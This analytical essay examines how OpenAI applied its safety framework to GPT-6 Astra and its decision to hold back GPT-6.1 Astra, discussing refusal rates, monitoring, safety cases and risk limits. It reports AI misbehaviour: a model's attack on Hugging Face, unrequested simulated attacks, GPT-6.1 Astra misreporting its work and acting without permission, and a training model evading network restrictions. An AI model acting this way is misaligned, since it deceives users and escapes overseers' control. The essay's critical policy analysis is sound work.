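Outsiders can't tell whether this broke the rule, because the rule requires OpenAI to have "specified" safeguards but not to have published them. Development could go on if staff had already written a Critical standard by 7 August. If they wrote it during August, a cautious reading of the rule would have stopped all work on Astra until they finished.

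A more literal reader could say that the rule never applied, because OpenAI rated Astra Critical only when it had safeguards to describe. This is a weakness in the rule, because OpenAI decides when to assign the rating and can keep developing the model until the safeguards are finished.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a Critical standard before it declared Astra's safeguards good enough. On 1 September, it said the safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious users from developing new exploits or attacking hardened targets with Astra, and must "rapidly detect and contain" harmful actions that the model takes on its own. It also mentioned "a very high standard for alignment". In the same post, OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It gave no figure for how strong the safeguards had to be or how strong they were.

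### The figures for Astra

When OpenAI introduced version 2 of the framework, it said the new version had "stronger requirements" for what sufficiently minimising a risk means in practice. Astra was the hardest test of those requirements so far, and OpenAI published some numbers.

In tests where users tried to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share not refused therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%, or to about a fifth. But Astra is also more capable at hacking. If one of its answers were ten times as likely as one of Sol's to lead to severe harm, the risk from such requests would still have doubled. OpenAI does not estimate that ratio.

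Refusals are only one layer of protection. Classifiers should catch some of the remaining requests, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher-risk. The share of attackers who get useful help is therefore probably smaller than 8.5%, unless they try many times. *Path to Astra* doesn't give a figure for all the layers together, or the refusal rate at which OpenAI would have called off the launch.

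OpenAI also tested whether Astra would repeat the Hugging Face attack. It gave the model the hardest tasks from the same hacking evaluation and planted fake targets in the surrounding systems to see whether it would pursue them instead of doing the tasks. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of tests. No attempts in 100 tests would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and no attempts in 1,000 with a rate of up to about 0.3%. The UK government's AI Security Institute later reported that a pre-release version of Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off sometimes carried out simulated attacks that nobody had asked for.

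Both sets of figures compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, which was involved in the Hugging Face attack, as Fortune (2026) reports. They show a large improvement, but that doesn't make Astra's remaining risk acceptable unless Sol's was.

OpenAI reduced the risk further by restricting the release. A small group of testers got Astra's most advanced cyber abilities first, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). People doing defensive security work were to get them next through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI expected the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work by everyone else, including tasks unrelated to hacking, and accepted this for the sake of caution.

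Even so, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the most capable model the company has broadly deployed. An outsider could have guessed that OpenAI would restrict a Critical model, but it would have been much harder to guess that it would release Astra without a new framework, 27 days after announcing that it couldn't rule out the Critical level.

### The model that OpenAI held back

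In late September, less than four weeks after that release, OpenAI scrapped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained why in a Wall Street Journal interview that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. She said the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra in two respects. It was more deceptive, not always telling users truthfully what it had or hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

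Jain named the faults but did not say what score would have been good enough. Her comparison with GPT-6 Astra suggests a rule that each model must be at least as well aligned as the one before. Outsiders could check this rule if OpenAI adopted it and published the scores. It would stop OpenAI from lowering its standards, but it would also permit whatever risk OpenAI had accepted in the previous release.

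In November, OpenAI gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model that it holds back until it can "meet our safety standards". Those standards can't be the High and Critical levels alone, because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though it was already at Critical. The new model differed in how it behaved, which OpenAI's framework addresses through its safeguards against misaligned models. OpenAI has published no pass mark for those safeguards.

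Chief executive Sam Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, saying the model wouldn't have been good for users. An assistant that misreports its own work is a bad product as well as a danger, so OpenAI might have dropped the model even without a safety policy. The company also hopes to train future models from the same base, so cancelling the launch didn't waste its whole investment. The decision is good evidence that alignment tests can stop a release, but weaker evidence that OpenAI enforces a limit on the risk of severe harm.

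A separate pause had begun about a week earlier. On 20 September, a model in training got round OpenAI's network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome (2026), a Chinese technology news site. The pause did not cover GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Safety cases without a stated limit

On 28 September, OpenAI published guidelines for what it hopes will become safety cases for training. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as arguing that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that the system "does not pose unacceptable risk". On either definition, the writer of a safety case has to know what counts as acceptable before reaching a conclusion.

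A safety case starts from a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims and supports each one with evidence. Suppose the main claim is that a model adds at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly risk of severe harm. The writers might allow 5 in 100,000 for misuse by customers, 3 in 100,000 for the model acting on its own and 2 in 100,000 for theft of the weights. If they think an unmonitored model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing severe harm on its own, monitoring has to prevent 97% of those cases.

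If the monitors fall short of that, this part of the argument fails, and the writers have to improve the monitors or make up the shortfall another way. Without a limit, reviewers would have no target to judge the monitors against.

A safety case needs some condition under which it would fail, but that condition doesn't have to be a probability limit. Under the British test of grossly disproportionate cost, a reviewer can reject a nuclear operator's safety case if it leaves out a cheap and effective safeguard. A safety case could also rest on the claim that a model has never tried to escape, which a single attempt would refute.

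OpenAI defines safety cases more loosely, as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk". This definition would cover an argument that the risk is far too high. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and warns that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. That is a good reason to expect wide margins of error, but OpenAI could still say what it is trying to show.

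The guidelines mostly describe good practice. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends penalising models that exploit flaws in their training environments, keeping records of their activity that nobody can alter, and using alerts that can pause a run before it does harm. Senior staff would have to approve the work, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI also wants people to argue beforehand about how the work could go wrong.

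Neither account of the guidelines mentions an acceptable level of risk. The closest thing is a recommendation to set "blocking thresholds" for models that recognise when they are being tested. These would stop a run, but they concern how far OpenAI can trust its tests, not how much harm it will risk. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, so they wouldn't have governed the decision to release Astra.

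OpenAI includes residual risk among its topics. Mowshowitz worries that OpenAI approaches safety by listing dangers one by one, which can miss dangers nobody listed. He doubts that following all the guidelines would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, but he still wants OpenAI to follow them.

By 18 November, seven weeks after calling safety cases an aspiration, OpenAI wrote that it had introduced them. Each model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. At each stage OpenAI asks whether the combined protections are "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access", but it does not define "sufficient" here or in the framework. OpenAI adds that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, so it is unclear how many the group will review.

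Some of the new rules are much more definite. OpenAI now believes it should train its most advanced models without live internet access, and has restructured its systems accordingly. ITHome reports that OpenAI can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so. An auditor could check both, though stopping a model quickly helps only after somebody has noticed a problem.

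In November OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will send a team of six to OpenAI for four months to test four claims, including that models haven't attempted subversion during internal use. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply for being unfavourable.

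This should make parts of OpenAI's safety argument checkable for the first time, because Apollo's claims can turn out to be false. If they do, OpenAI will still have to decide how many attempts at subversion, and of what kind, are too many.

### Judgement that worked, or judgement nobody can check

OpenAI can make a good case that its judgement worked. It delayed Astra, restricted its most dangerous abilities, accepted the extra computing that monitoring required and dropped the next model within a month. It also stopped its most advanced training for 11 days and, according to InfoCom, later said that the pause had hurt its competitive position.

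OpenAI might not have made all of these decisions under a numerical limit. Nobody could have estimated how much GPT-6.1 Astra's dishonesty about its own work added to the yearly chance of thousands of deaths. A company that looked only at its limit could have called the addition negligible and released the model. OpenAI relied on judgement, so it could act on a warning sign that no risk model covered.

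But the same kind of judgement had failed in July. Constantin reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI was cautious in August partly because of that mistake.

Outsiders are also less likely to notice when OpenAI wrongly releases a model than when it wrongly stops one. Stopping a model makes the news, but a release that should have been stopped looks like any other until something goes wrong, which may take years. Even if Astra added a 1 in 100 chance of severe harm per year, a hundred times the limit in the earlier examples, there would be about a 99.7% chance that it caused no such harm in its first three months.

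David Robinson led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned, so he saw such decisions from inside. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is 'Broken'*, he wrote in an October essay in The Atlantic that releasing models and then fixing the problems "guarantees periodic failures". He wants AI companies to operate more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

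That sounds like SaferAI's argument, but Robinson blames OpenAI's culture of haste more than any missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. If he is right, a stated limit would help less than its supporters hope, since a company in a hurry can rush a risk estimate as easily as a judgement. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

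But his criticism doesn't make the existing decisions easier to check. OpenAI has been fairly predictable in rating models cautiously when it is unsure of their abilities, but much less so in deciding when safeguards are good enough. If it had released GPT-6.1 Astra and declared the risk "sufficiently" minimised, as it did for GPT-6 Astra, outsiders could have objected to the model's behaviour, but they couldn't have shown that the release broke a stated limit.
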